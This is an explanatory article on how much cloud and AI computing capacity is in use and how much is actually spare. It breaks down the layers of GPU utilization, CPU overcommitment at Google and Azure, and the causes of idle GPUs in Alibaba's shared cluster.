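# How much of the world's cloud and AI computing capacity is in use, and how much is spare

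## What does it mean to say that a data center is 40% utilized?

Cloud providers, AI developers and universities keep their large computers in data centers, buildings that supply the machines with power, cooling and network connections. A data center's utilization is, loosely, the share of its computing capacity that is in use. The figure matters most to those who need a lot of computing quickly, such as a government in an emergency or a company whose own machines have failed. They would want to know how much capacity is unused, and how much of that they could have without taking it from someone else.

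Published figures don't make clear what "utilized" means. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), a paper on AI chips that jobs occupy without producing useful output, cites utilization estimates from 5% to 50%. Utilization does differ between operators, but they also use the term for different measurements. A single data center can correctly be described as 93%, 48% and 19% utilized on the same afternoon, depending on what is measured.

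A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), usually from Nvidia, though Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a group of servers on a shared fast network, so that one job can run across many of them, and an operator's fleet is all the machines it runs. A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines and queues the rest. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs its task well. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot's user.

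### The layers of capacity

In a hypothetical fleet, the operator has bought 1,000 GPUs, but only 900 have power. The other 100 are dark GPUs, which cannot run, usually because the electricity has not arrived or the building is unfinished. The inventory lists all 1,000, so someone has to check it against what is plugged in to find the dark ones.

Suppose 40 of the 900 are broken or unreliable, which leaves 860 healthy. Deciding which GPUs count as healthy is partly a matter of judgment. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, describes a training cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers. Its operators excluded slow servers as well as dead ones, because in synchronized training a single slow server delays all the others. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. A slow server still computes, and might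 run a small job perfectly well even though it is no use for the largest ones.

The scheduler has assigned 800 of the 860 to jobs. The share of a fleet's accelerators assigned to jobs is its allocation ratio, which comes from the scheduler's log. The ratio depends on whether the denominator includes hours when hardware was down. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page gives a year-to-date figure for a cluster at the university of 77.7% excluding those hours and 73.5% including them.

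The same page labels its figures "Allocated, not measured". Slurm, the cluster's scheduler, records that a job received a GPU but not whether the job kept it busy. A scheduler log amounts to a start time, an end time and a list of machines, so a simulation that used its GPU fully all night and a session that a researcher opened and forgot can leave the same entry. To tell them apart, the university would need to collect readings from each GPU, and it has not yet deployed the software to do so. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) monitored 319 GPUs at Princeton for ten days in fall 2024 and found that 2.82% of reserved GPU time went to jobs that left their GPUs completely idle. Most of that time belonged to jobs lasting more than eight hours.

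In the invented fleet, the 800 assigned GPUs are busy 60% of the time, so 480 are working at an average moment. Abandoned sessions explain little of this idle time. A GPU also sits idle while it waits for data from storage, instructions from the server's ordinary processor, or results from other GPUs. In one 16-GPU job at Princeton, probably AI training, the network was the bottleneck, and the GPUs were consistently idle about one-seventh of the time. On the Polaris supercomputer, each job has exclusive use of all four GPUs in every server it occupies. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) found that about three quarters of Polaris jobs used their GPUs for half or less of their running time. That result counts jobs, not hours, so a brief test has the same weight as a long simulation.

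The last factor is the speed of the busy chips, which in this fleet is 40% of the peak rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. For AI models, the usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the arithmetic a model strictly needs per second divided by the peak arithmetic rate of the chips running it. Developers calculate MFU from the model's throughput, such as the amount of text it processes each second. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts well-optimized training at 35% to 45% of what the chips can deliver. At 40% of peak, 480 busy GPUs do as much arithmetic as 192 GPUs running at full speed.

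| Layer | GPUs left | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 1,000 | Inventory |
| Powered | 900 | Inventory, checked against power connections |
| Healthy | 860 | Health checks and fault logs |
| Assigned to a job | 800 | Scheduler log |
| Busy, on average | 480 | Counter on the GPU |
| Equivalent at peak arithmetic | 192 | Model throughput |

The manager of this cluster can correctly report 93% utilization, because 800 of the 860 working GPUs have jobs. The finance department can report 48%, because it paid for 1,000 GPUs and 480 are busy. An engineer who compares the arithmetic done with the arithmetic paid for gets 19%, the equivalent of 192 GPUs out of 1,000. Someone who counts only the 480 busy GPUs gets 40% for the same arithmetic. A reader who took that 40% to mean that 600 GPUs were free would overestimate the number by a factor of ten, because only 60 working GPUs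 have no job.

The other 81% is equivalent to the arithmetic capacity of 808 GPUs. Of these, 100 lack power, 40 are faulty, and 60 have no job. Waiting within jobs accounts for another 320, and the slowness of busy chips accounts for the equivalent of 288. Three quarters of the shortfall is therefore in jobs that already hold GPUs. Better software might recover some of that capacity for those same jobs, but an operator cannot offer it to a new user as free machines. At most, the new user could share a GPU with the job already on it, if that job tolerates sharing.

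*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar chain into a formula for Google's TPU fleet. It multiplies three ratios: the share of fleet time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once, the share of that time in which the jobs make lasting progress, and the ratio of ideal to actual running time during that progress. The second ratio, which engineers call goodput, is stricter than the share of time the chips are busy. Training jobs save their state at intervals, in checkpoints, and a job that crashes must redo everything since the last one. The chips were busy during the lost work, but that time doesn't count toward goodput. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a goodput of 77.0% for a 21.9-day run of pretraining, the long first stage of training.

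### What the counter on the chip measures

Figures for "GPU utilization" often come from a counter in Nvidia's management software, which the command-line tool nvidia-smi displays. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time, over a sample period of a second or less, during which at least one kernel (a piece of code that runs on the GPU) was executing. The counter doesn't measure how much of the GPU the kernel occupies. An Nvidia A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the processing. Sheinberg and colleagues tested the counter by running an endless loop on varying numbers of SMs and found that it can read 100% when a job uses only one.

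The kernel doesn't have to accomplish anything either. GPUs working on one large job often use kernels to exchange data, and if the exchange jams, the chips wait indefinitely while the kernel keeps running. *I paid for the whole GPU* (2025), a guide from the GPU rental company Modal, points out that such a deadlocked system reads as fully utilized. Modal's staff detect the fault by monitoring power draw and heat.

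SM utilization, which Nvidia calls SM activity, is a better measure. It is the share of time that each SM had something running, averaged over all SMs, so the loop on one SM scores just under 1%. But according to Nvidia's *Profiling* documentation, an SM that is waiting for data from memory still counts as active, and a reading of 80% or more is necessary but not sufficient for effective use. The documentation also explains that a reading of 20% can mean either that a fifth of the SMs were active the whole time or that all of them were active for a fifth of the time. A second job could in principle run on the idle SMs in the first case, but would have to take turns with the existing job in the second.

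A further counter measures the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of an AI model's matrix arithmetic. CoreWeave, another company that rents out GPUs, tells customers that high GPU utilization with low tensor activity is normal for some jobs, especially those limited by memory or communication between chips. Such a job may need the whole GPU even when the tensor cores are mostly idle, so a low tensor reading does not mean the chip is available.

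"Occupancy" is an even less reliable word. Among engineers who tune GPU code, it means the number of thread groups resident on an SM as a share of one of two possible maximums. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) measured a kernel that kept 7.6 groups resident, which is 12% of the 64 that the hardware allows and 95% of the 8 that can fit given the kernel's resource needs. At Google, as Wongpanich and colleagues use the term, occupancy means the fraction of accelerators that the scheduler has allocated to jobs.

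The scheduler's figures can differ greatly from the chip's. In a cluster of 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an allocation ratio of 93% and a median SM utilization of 6% for online inference, the serving of live users. The 6% covers only the largest part of the cluster's work.

### Averages, peaks and headroom

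Every figure so far is an average over time, so it doesn't show peaks in demand. A service that needs 100 GPUs in its busiest hour and 40 on average over the day is 40% utilized if it holds 100, but it has none to spare in that hour. Modal treats the ratio of peak to average demand, here 2.5, as the critical number for a customer deciding whether to reserve GPUs. Customers with a high ratio who rely on reservations end up with idle GPUs, missed service targets or both.

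Headroom is capacity that an operator or customer deliberately keeps free for peaks, failures or growth. *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives an example. A customer spreads a service over several zones, which are separate groups of data centers, and runs enough machines in each that the service survives the loss of one. With three zones, any two must be able to carry the full load, so each needs capacity for half of it and the customer pays for 150% of what the load requires. Even at the busiest moment of the year, a third of that capacity is unused, but the customer needs all of it in case a zone fails. AWS notes that it costs less to run fewer machines and launch replacements after a failure, but this works only if the provider has machines free at that moment, so the provider has to hold the headroom instead.

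Headroom can include both unassigned machines and machines that the scheduler has assigned to users. In the cluster that Lablup describes, the operators assigned 60 servers to training and kept three unassigned as replacements. Google leaves some machines underused so that high-priority jobs can start quickly. At Alibaba, much of the headroom is in GPUs assigned to users, who told Li and colleagues that they request more than they normally need so that they can cover daily peaks, failures elsewhere and special events. Those GPUs are recorded as assigned in a scheduler log, even though counters on the chips show very little activity.

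Idle capacity is spare only if it could take new work now without stopping or delaying other work, and without using up headroom that somebody needs. A cluster can therefore have low utilization and almost no spare capacity. The Princeton GPUs averaged 29% compute use over the ten days, while the median job that asked for more than one GPU waited two days in the queue. *DeepShare* (2026) reports on a university cluster of 219 GPUs that averaged 19.8% over a week, while jobs waited because administrators had given each group a fixed monthly quota. Better rules for sharing might have helped the people in both queues, but an outsider with an urgent job would have been competing with them.

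If the operator of the invented fleet holds back working machines in the same proportion as Lablup, three in every 63, then about 40 of the 60 unassigned GPUs are headroom and about 20 are spare. The 20 is also an average, so the fleet might have no spare GPUs at three in the afternoon and a hundred at four in the morning.

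## How busy are ordinary cloud servers?

An ordinary cloud server has no accelerator and runs its programs on a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip whose cores can each work on a different task. Operators have measured CPU utilization for much longer than GPU utilization, and the CPU figures are easier to interpret. A core at 40% utilization was running a program 40% of the time, though this includes time spent waiting for memory, as it does for a GPU.

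Google has published some of the most detailed records of server use. Its scheduler, Borg, manages the machines behind almost every Google service. These include the machines that run its cloud products, according to Wilkes (2020) in *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data*. Google has released two month-long sets of Borg's records, called traces. One covers a cluster of about 12,600 machines in May 2011, and the other covers eight clusters with 96,400 machines in May 2019. Both predate the current demand for AI computing, so they are best treated as historical data.

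### Google's machines in 2011 and 2019

Google reports that the median machine in its 2011 cluster used about 30% of its CPU capacity. In the 2019 clusters, the median ranged from 50% to 77%. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) compares usage data from the two years and puts the increase at 20–40% for CPU and 3–30% for memory. These must be percentage points, since a 40% increase on 30% would give only 42%. Even then, the top of the CPU range is below the 47-point rise from 30% to 77%.

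The medians compared here come from a single five-minute period in the middle of the day, and load in these clusters is higher by day than at night. Over the whole month the change is less clear. Tirmazi and colleagues write in one place that average utilization increased, mostly because of low-priority batch work, and in another that the share of resources actually consumed has not risen significantly. The load did become more even, with fewer machines running above 80% of their CPU capacity in 2019 than in 2011 and fewer nearly idle.

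What clearly grew was the amount of work that Google accepted onto each machine.

### How Google fits more work onto a machine

Each Borg task runs on one machine and has a limit, the most CPU and memory it is supposed to need, which Borg uses to decide where the task fits. People set limits high because a task with too little memory can crash and one with too little CPU can miss its deadlines. In Google's production tier, which includes the services that users see, tasks used only about 30% of the CPU allocated to them and about 65% of the memory. If the CPU limits of such tasks added up to a machine's full CPU capacity, its CPU would be about 30% busy.

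Google's first remedy is to correct the requests with a program called Autopilot, which adjusts a job's limits as it runs, based on its past use. For the vast majority of jobs, full use of Autopilot cut the gap between the CPU limit and the highest observed use by more than 25%. But a limit still has to cover the busiest part of the day, and Autopilot can't change it more than a few times a day because raising it may force other tasks off the machine.

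The second remedy is overcommitment, which means promising tasks more resources than the machine has. It works because tasks seldom peak together. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) added up the peaks of the individual tasks on each machine in the 2019 trace. At the median, the total was almost 50% higher than the machine's real peak. By 2019, the task limits on Google's clusters added up to well over 100% of capacity for both CPU and memory.

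Google then fills the remaining gaps with work that can wait. Its best-effort batch tier, for jobs with no promised level of service, used about 20% of the clusters' capacity in 2019. This was considerably more than in 2011, although use by the even lower free tier fell. When a production task needs room, Borg evicts a lower-priority task and usually restarts it elsewhere in the cluster. Only 3.2% of the jobs and reservations in the 2019 trace had any part evicted, and under 0.2% of those in the production tier did. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, a 2015 paper by Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, attributes the system's high utilization to this combination of packing, overcommitment and sharing.

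### How much more overcommitment can give

Bashir and colleagues tested a more careful form of overcommitment on about 24,000 Google machines for a month. Half kept the existing rule, which assumes that tasks will together use no more than a fixed fraction of their limits, with safety checks that engineers had added over the years. The other half predicted their own peaks from the last ten hours of use, in two ways:

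- the machine's average total use plus three standard deviations
- the sum, over all its tasks, of the level that each task stayed below 80% of the time

The new rule used the higher prediction and made the rest of the machine available to the scheduler. It counted tasks less than two hours old at their full limits.

The existing rule provided over 10% more usable CPU capacity than no overcommitment, and the new rule provided over 16% more, so Google already had most of the gain before the experiment. Machines with the new rule received more work and actually used about 6% more CPU than the others. Tasks also waited slightly less for a core, because the new rule put less work on the busiest machines.

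Usable capacity here means room where the scheduler may place tasks. Google uses the added capacity to run more of its own work and buy fewer machines, so a 16% gain doesn't leave 16% of the fleet free for others.

The median machine in the experiment used between 40% and 50% of its CPU. That is lower than in the 2019 snapshot, perhaps because the experiment ran day and night and counted only delay-sensitive tasks. The busiest 1% of machines were above 70%, and those machines determine how much work the operator can assign. Bashir and colleagues separately measured how often the predicted peak for each machine fell below its true future peak. The longest waits for a core grew by about 14% for each additional percentage point of time that the prediction was too low.

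Running out of memory is more disruptive than running out of CPU. Tasks slow down when they need more CPU than a machine has, but when they need more memory than it has, the operating system may have to suspend or kill some of them. An operator can recover from a bad guess about CPU in a fraction of a second, whereas a killed task loses any unsaved work.

Overcommitment also depends on workloads peaking at different times, and a failure can make their peaks coincide. Tirmazi and colleagues hypothesize that this may be one reason Google's average utilization remains fairly low despite its efforts to raise it. Google's clusters may have to keep room for the load of one that fails, as AWS's customers do with their three zones.

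Very large jobs make it risky to fill a cluster completely. In the 2019 trace, the largest 1% of jobs used over 99% of the CPU time. For a single queue with random arrivals, the average wait, measured in average job lengths, is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (C² + 1) / 2

where ρ is the share of time the server is busy and C² is the variance of job sizes divided by the square of their mean. If C² is 1, as in many textbook examples, a server that is busy half the time makes jobs wait one job length on average. For Google's jobs C² was about 23,000, which gives a wait of more than 11,000 job lengths at the same utilization. A cluster of 12,000 machines is nothing like a single queue, and most Borg tasks start within seconds. Still, the formula shows how small jobs can get stuck behind huge ones at moderate utilization, unless the operator gives them priority or keeps some machines out of the large jobs' reach.

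### Servers rented to outside customers

Google knows which of its own jobs can wait, but a cloud provider knows much less about the jobs its customers run. Customers rent virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate computer with a fixed number of cores and amount of memory but shares a physical server with other VMs. The provider can see how busy a VM's cores are, but usually not what the VM is doing or how much a delay would matter, so it has to assume that any regular VM might be serving users who need quick responses.

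Microsoft has published traces of VMs on Azure, its cloud platform, from 2017 and 2019. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) uses newer data, covering over one million VMs during two weeks in May 2024. It divides unused capacity into three kinds. Unallocated capacity is unsold or held back by the platform. Stranded capacity is also unallocated, but the provider can't sell it because the server has run out of another resource, such as memory. Underutilized capacity is allocated to a customer's VM that isn't using it.

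Much of Azure's idle CPU capacity is allocated to virtual machines (VMs) that don't fully use it. *Memory-Harvesting VMs in Cloud Platforms*, by Fuerst, Novaković and colleagues, examined thousands of Azure servers over three weeks in 2021 and found that more than half had over 80% of their cores allocated. Most servers had 50% to 70% of their memory allocated. In the 2024 data from Reidys and colleagues, most VMs that lasted more than a day averaged below 50% of their CPU. VMs lasting more than a day made up only 28% of the total but held about 96% of the allocated core-hours. Their true average CPU use is lower than reported, because the data recorded the highest reading in each five-minute interval.

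Other data show even lower use. *SmartHarvest* (Wang, Arya and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier Azure measurement in which 75% of VMs averaged 25% use or less. *HardHarvest* (2025) reports that in traces from Alibaba, half the instances of microservices, the small programs that together make up a large online service, used less than 16.1% of their cores on average. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, puts average CPU use at 8%. These averages count different things. A thousand tiny VMs at 5% use can pull down an average over VMs even though they hold very few cores.

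A provider could overcommit its servers as Google does, but it would soon run short of a resource other than CPU. Reidys and colleagues calculated how many more VMs of a typical shape would fit on each server, first with CPU sold normally and then with the idle CPU in existing VMs put to use.

| Resource | Stranded, CPU sold normally | Stranded, idle CPU reused | Time as the bottleneck, CPU sold normally | Time as the bottleneck, idle CPU reused |
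|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 8% | 25% | 69% | 33% |
| Memory | 18% | 8% | 29% | 49% |
| Network | 29% | 22% | 2% | 18% |
| Local solid-state storage | 54% | 52% | under 1% | under 1% |

Reusing idle cores lets Azure fit more VMs, but memory then becomes the most common bottleneck, and a quarter of the CPU capacity can't be used because other resources run out first. Counting only idle cores would therefore overestimate how many more VMs Azure could hold.

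Reidys and colleagues propose overcommitting every resource and placing VMs that peak at noon on the same servers as VMs that peak at night. This is feasible because CPU peaks were spread evenly over the day and most VMs behaved similarly each day. In tests with real workloads and production traces, the method fitted up to about 26% more VMs with little loss of performance. As at Google, this lets the same servers host more customers.

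### Borrowing idle cores

Microsoft has also developed the Harvest VM, which has a small guaranteed size and grows into any unallocated cores on its server. It shrinks when a regular customer needs those cores, and Azure evicts it only if the customer needs the guaranteed part as well. *Providing SLOs for Resource-Harvesting VMs in Cloud Platforms* (Ambati, Goiri and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the design, found that unallocated capacity was plentiful but varied widely over time and between servers. Harvest VMs running software adapted to their changing size delivered the same computing power as regular VMs at 91% lower cost.

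Wang and colleagues went further and borrowed cores that customers had paid for but were not using. Their system, SmartHarvest, predicts many times a minute how many cores the regular VMs will soon need, keeps a small idle buffer, and lends out the rest. It penalizes low guesses more than high ones, because a low guess slows a paying customer while a high one only leaves some cores idle. In their experiments, the slowest 1% of the customers' requests became at most 10% slower. Moving a core back took about 10 milliseconds with Azure's standard mechanism and well under one with a modified version. Fuerst and colleagues note that memory takes longer to reclaim from a harvesting VM, sometimes tens of seconds, which a new customer would spend waiting for a machine to start.

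Meta keeps its servers busier in quiet hours by delaying some of its own work. It has an internal platform that runs functions, short programs triggered by events, on more than 100,000 servers. Some functions have to run immediately, but others can wait for hours. In 2023 Meta described how the platform postpones functions that can wait until quiet hours and sends work to regions with free machines. This reduced the peak load from 4.3 times the lowest load to 1.4 times. If a platform has just enough servers for its peak, that change raises how busy it is at its quietest from 23% to 71%. Meta's platform averaged 66% CPU utilization over the day, which its engineers believed, from anecdotal knowledge, might be several times the level of typical platforms of this kind.

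The 66% figure applies to one platform, whose work is unusually easy to move. A company that already runs postponed work at night also has fewer idle cores to offer newcomers during those hours.

### What idle CPU cores can do in place of accelerators

Operators can often run useful work on CPU servers' reserve capacity until it is needed. Suppose a cluster uses 40% of its cores for production services and 20% for batch jobs, and leaves 40% idle. If another site fails and production work rises by half, production needs 60% of the cores, which leaves 20% idle if the batch jobs keep running. An urgent new user could therefore use the whole idle 40% until the failure, provided the operator could take half of it back almost instantly. In practice the user would get less, because some cores would be stranded and some machines would already be near their peak load.

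Only some work can run on those terms. Wang and colleagues list data analysis, web crawling and machine learning training as batch work that could use harvested cores, and they ran a machine learning job on such cores in one test. An AI developer could use them to filter text for a training run, run simulations, or test code that a model has written. Moving these tasks off accelerator servers may also reduce the time GPUs spend waiting for their own server's CPU. Small models can run entirely on CPUs.

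Idle CPU cores are a poor substitute for accelerators for training large models. A CPU core does far less matrix arithmetic than an accelerator, so the job would have to be spread over many servers, which would spend much of their time exchanging results. Harvested cores can also disappear from any server at any time, which would delay the entire synchronized training job. Agarwal, Noghabi and colleagues found in *Unlocking unallocated cloud capacity for long, uninterruptible workloads* that the changing size of Harvest VMs severely slows long jobs that are hard to pause or move, even when those jobs need no accelerator.

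Operators can't simply apply the same methods to idle GPUs either. Reidys and colleagues classify CPU time as easy to reassign between VMs but GPUs as hard to reassign, because cloud platforms typically give a VM direct access to the device. A provider can use a customer's idle core for other work and return it within milliseconds. To reuse an idle GPU, it usually has to give the whole device to another job and stop that job when the GPU is needed again, as it does with spot jobs.

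## Why do GPUs in a large shared fleet sit idle while users wait?

Alibaba's internal departments rent GPUs from a shared cluster instead of running their own. Li and colleagues analyzed and released six months of the cluster's records from 2025, and presented their study in July 2026. By the end of the six months, the cluster had 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers, and 81 departments used it for online shopping, advertising, logistics, financial services and other businesses. The records exclude the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which typically runs on separate clusters with the most advanced chips.

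Online inference makes up 54.6% of the cluster's work, offline inference 21.6%, and training 19.5%. Offline inference runs models in batches, for example to test them or to generate data, so no user is waiting for an answer. Departments can run a job at high priority or as a low-priority spot job. Spot jobs cost less, but they may have to stop when a high-priority job needs their GPUs. The scheduler never stops a high-priority job to make room for another. Nearly all online inference and 94% of training run at high priority, while 99% of offline inference runs as spot jobs.

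On average, high-priority jobs hold 68% of the GPUs, and spot jobs bring the total to 93%. Both figures describe the same fleet over the same months, so they don't show how many GPUs jobs would hold without the spot system. Departments might have run some of the spot work at high priority if there had been no discount.

The fleet also grew during the study. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, which uses the same records, reports 111,321 GPUs at the start and 587.7 million GPU-hours in total, or about 132,000 GPUs on average. At an allocation ratio of 93%, about 9,000 GPUs would be unassigned at the average fleet size and about 11,000 at the final size.

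High-priority users hardly wait for these GPUs. Half of all jobs start within a second, and 90% of high-priority tasks start within 101 seconds. The jobs most likely to wait are therefore spot jobs and jobs with requirements that the idle GPUs don't meet. Quotas probably help keep high-priority waits short, because a department can't request more GPUs than its quota allows, so some unmet demand never reaches the queue. An older Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs had long queues even while many of its GPUs were idle. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2024 the cluster's eight-GPU tasks waited a median of 4.8 hours, while 26% of its A100s and 32% of its H800s, a newer Nvidia model, had no job.

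### Stranded GPUs and missing CPU cores

Fragmentation means idle GPUs are too scattered for a large job to use together. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which three machines have 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs, ten in all. A job needs two groups of four, and each group has to fit inside one machine, where GPUs exchange data much faster than they do between machines. Only one machine has at least four free GPUs, so the job can't start. Engineers call the leftover GPUs on part-used machines stranded.

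A GPU job also needs CPU cores to fetch and prepare its data. An Alibaba server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs may have 192 cores. A job that requests eight GPUs and 128 cores can't start there if other jobs hold more than 64 cores, even when all eight GPUs are free. Alibaba runs CPU-only jobs on its GPU servers to use idle cores, and on 80% of the servers these jobs use more cores than the GPU jobs do. They may therefore take cores that a later GPU job would need. They also slow the GPU jobs already running there. Median SM utilization in training is 10% lower on those servers.

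Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of request and counted how many idle GPUs could not serve each one.

| Request | Idle GPUs that can't serve it | Share of all idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 8 cores | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 GPU, 12 cores | 2,000 | 6% |
| 4 GPUs, 32 cores | 3,000 | 11% |
| 4 GPUs, 48 cores | 4,000 | 14% |
| 4 GPUs, 64 cores | 5,000 | 16% |
| 8 GPUs, 64 cores | 5,000 | 17% |
| 8 GPUs, 96 cores | 7,000 | 22% |
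| 8 GPUs, 128 cores | 9,000 | 28% |

Stranding is the main obstacle for requests ranging from 4 GPUs with 32 CPU cores to 8 GPUs with 64. For the smallest and largest requests in the table, a shortage of CPU cores matters more than stranding. Leftover fractions of a single GPU block almost no requests, although earlier research on fragmentation concentrated on them.

Even so, 72% of the idle GPUs could have served the most demanding of these requests, so fragmentation within machines can't explain why most of the idle GPUs had no work. Such fragmentation is a bigger obstacle for jobs that need many machines.

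### Large jobs and the one-switch rule

In Alibaba's network, each access switch connects 32 to 64 servers, usually with 256 to 512 GPUs of a single type. Data travelling between switches passes through further layers with less bandwidth. In a benchmark of allreduce, the operation that combines results from all the GPUs in a job, GPUs under one switch had 27% more bandwidth than GPUs spread over several. Users with large jobs therefore often require all their GPUs to be under the same switch.

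Li and colleagues counted how many large jobs the idle GPUs could run with and without this rule. Each job needed 12 CPU cores per GPU. The L20 is another Nvidia model, and XPU-A is the study's code name for a chip from another company.

| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
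| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Mixed types allowed | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

There were enough idle A100s for eight 128-GPU jobs, but no single switch had 128 idle A100s with enough cores. For the H20, requiring all of a job's GPUs to be on one switch roughly halves the number of 128-GPU jobs that could run and cuts the number of 256-GPU jobs by nearly three quarters.

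Li and colleagues suggest that allowing mixed GPU types would ease the problem, but their figures show little gain from combining types within one job. Without the one-switch rule, the four types could take 141 jobs of 128 GPUs if each job used a single type, and 144 if jobs could mix types. With the rule, the total is 94 either way, because GPUs under one switch are all the same type. However, a user gains a lot by accepting whichever type is free.

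A user in a hurry might also do better to ignore the one-switch rule. Suppose a job spends a fifth of its time exchanging data and can't compute during the exchange. If the exchange takes 27% longer across switches, the whole job takes about 5% longer. Most users would accept that to start immediately, although jobs that spend more of their time exchanging data would slow down more.

### Chips that users avoid

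XPU-A accounts for 87 of the 144 jobs in the test, mainly because few departments wanted it. More than 99% of Alibaba's jobs require a specific GPU type, so a job that requires an H20 cannot use an idle XPU-A. High-priority jobs held 43% of the XPU-As and 77% of the H20s.

The XPU-A has twice the memory of an H20 and 37% more peak arithmetic, but it ran generative AI models at only 80% of the H20's speed because the standard software didn't suit its design. In one routine that processes a user's prompt, some parts of the chip finished early and waited for the part with the most text to handle. Alibaba's engineers divided the work differently and made that routine 1.58 times as fast.

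After this and other improvements, the XPU-A matched the H20 on several of Alibaba's Qwen language models, and high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many XPU-As as before. The idle XPU-As were spare capacity for anyone whose software could use them, but better software also attracts regular users, so fewer of the chips sit idle.

### Moving jobs to free whole machines

An operator can reduce stranding by moving jobs. Suppose two eight-GPU machines each run one four-GPU job. Moving both jobs onto one machine frees the other. Some partly used machines are unavoidable, since a five-GPU task leaves three GPUs idle unless smaller tasks can use them.

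Zhou and Wu proved that careful placement keeps the number of part-used machines within two of the minimum possible, however large the cluster. This requires moving jobs each time one leaves, and the proof assumes that every multi-GPU piece of a job needs two, four or eight GPUs. In two traces of real training jobs, fewer than 0.5% of the pieces needed any other number of GPUs above one. An operator that could move every job freely could therefore, in principle, remove nearly all avoidable stranding.

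Alibaba can't move every task freely. It has locked 40% of tasks in place because they are critical to the business, and other rules limit which tasks may share a server. When it does move a task, it starts a new copy before stopping the old one to avoid interrupting services.

Its defragmentation program splits the servers at random into groups of 500 and tries to empty the ones that are easiest to clear. If no other server has room for a task, the program looks for a chain of moves. It might move a task from server B to server C so that a task from server A fits on B, which leaves A empty. The program limits the length of these chains and repeats the process up to five times with new groups. It chooses the moves in under two minutes, whereas an exact calculation took about five minutes for a cluster of 25 servers and two days for 100.

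In a replay of two months of records, the program reduced the number of part-used servers by 20.2%. This figure doesn't measure how many stranded GPUs became usable. Defragmentation gathers idle GPUs into larger groups without adding to their number, so it helps an eight-GPU job but makes no difference to someone who needs one GPU at a time.

For jobs that span several servers, the scheduler tries to use as few switches as possible. It scores each placement by its entropy,

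H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the job's GPUs under switch i. A 128-GPU job under one switch scores 0. With 120 GPUs under one switch and 8 under another it scores 0.23, and an even split scores 0.69. The scheduler prefers the lowest score. Li and colleagues give no figure for how much capacity this recovers, and they consider the placement of several large jobs at once an open problem.

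### GPUs that users hold but barely use

A larger amount of idle capacity is on GPUs that already have jobs. The median SM utilization of online inference is only 6%, partly because departments keep headroom. The cluster's load also falls at night, when departments request fewer GPUs for online inference and training, and the online services they keep running are less busy. Training jobs that continue overnight stay as busy as in the daytime.

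Running several jobs on one GPU could reduce idle capacity, but Alibaba's departments have largely stopped doing so. In a 2020 trace from another Alibaba cluster, 81% of tasks requested part of a GPU, and these tasks accounted for 45% of all the GPU capacity requested. In the 2025 records, such tasks were 15% of all tasks and accounted for 2% of the capacity requested.

Memory is one reason. Generative AI models in online inference use 94% of their GPU's memory but only 5% of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A model's parameters have to stay in memory even when nobody is using the service. Older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products, use 20% of the memory and 6% of the SMs. Li and colleagues see the two kinds as complementary, since an older model could run on SMs that a generative one leaves idle. But if their GPUs are the same size, the two models together would need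 114% of one GPU's memory. An older model that uses 20% of a small GPU's memory might still fit in the 6% left free on a larger GPU.

The other reason is that two jobs on one GPU compete for its processing units and memory bandwidth, so an online service may miss its deadlines. Nvidia's tools for dividing a GPU into fixed parts reduce this interference, but a fixed part can't grow when a service gets busy. If the jobs take turns instead, a customer's request may have to wait for the other job's turn to end. Alibaba has not found a way to share GPUs at this scale that is safe for online services.

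Some jobs hold GPUs without ever starting work. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* found that 52.7% of about 40 million job records in the trace never became ready, meaning that the job received GPUs but didn't finish loading its software. This figure counts each record once, whatever its size or length, so it doesn't measure the share of GPU time wasted. About 80% of the records are for offline inference, and only 42% of those became ready, compared with 92% of the records for training, which often ties up many GPUs for longer.

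### Spot jobs and Standby

Since sharing a GPU rarely works, Alibaba assigns whole GPUs for limited periods. Its spot system uses GPUs that no high-priority job has claimed and some that departments temporarily give up.

A department can give up GPUs in return for a rebate by marking a high-priority task as "Standby" for a chosen period, such as the night. The system stops sending requests to the task and replaces its main program with a command that does nothing, so a spot job can use the GPUs. The rest of the task's software environment stays in place, which lets the task restart without finding a new server or downloading its files again.

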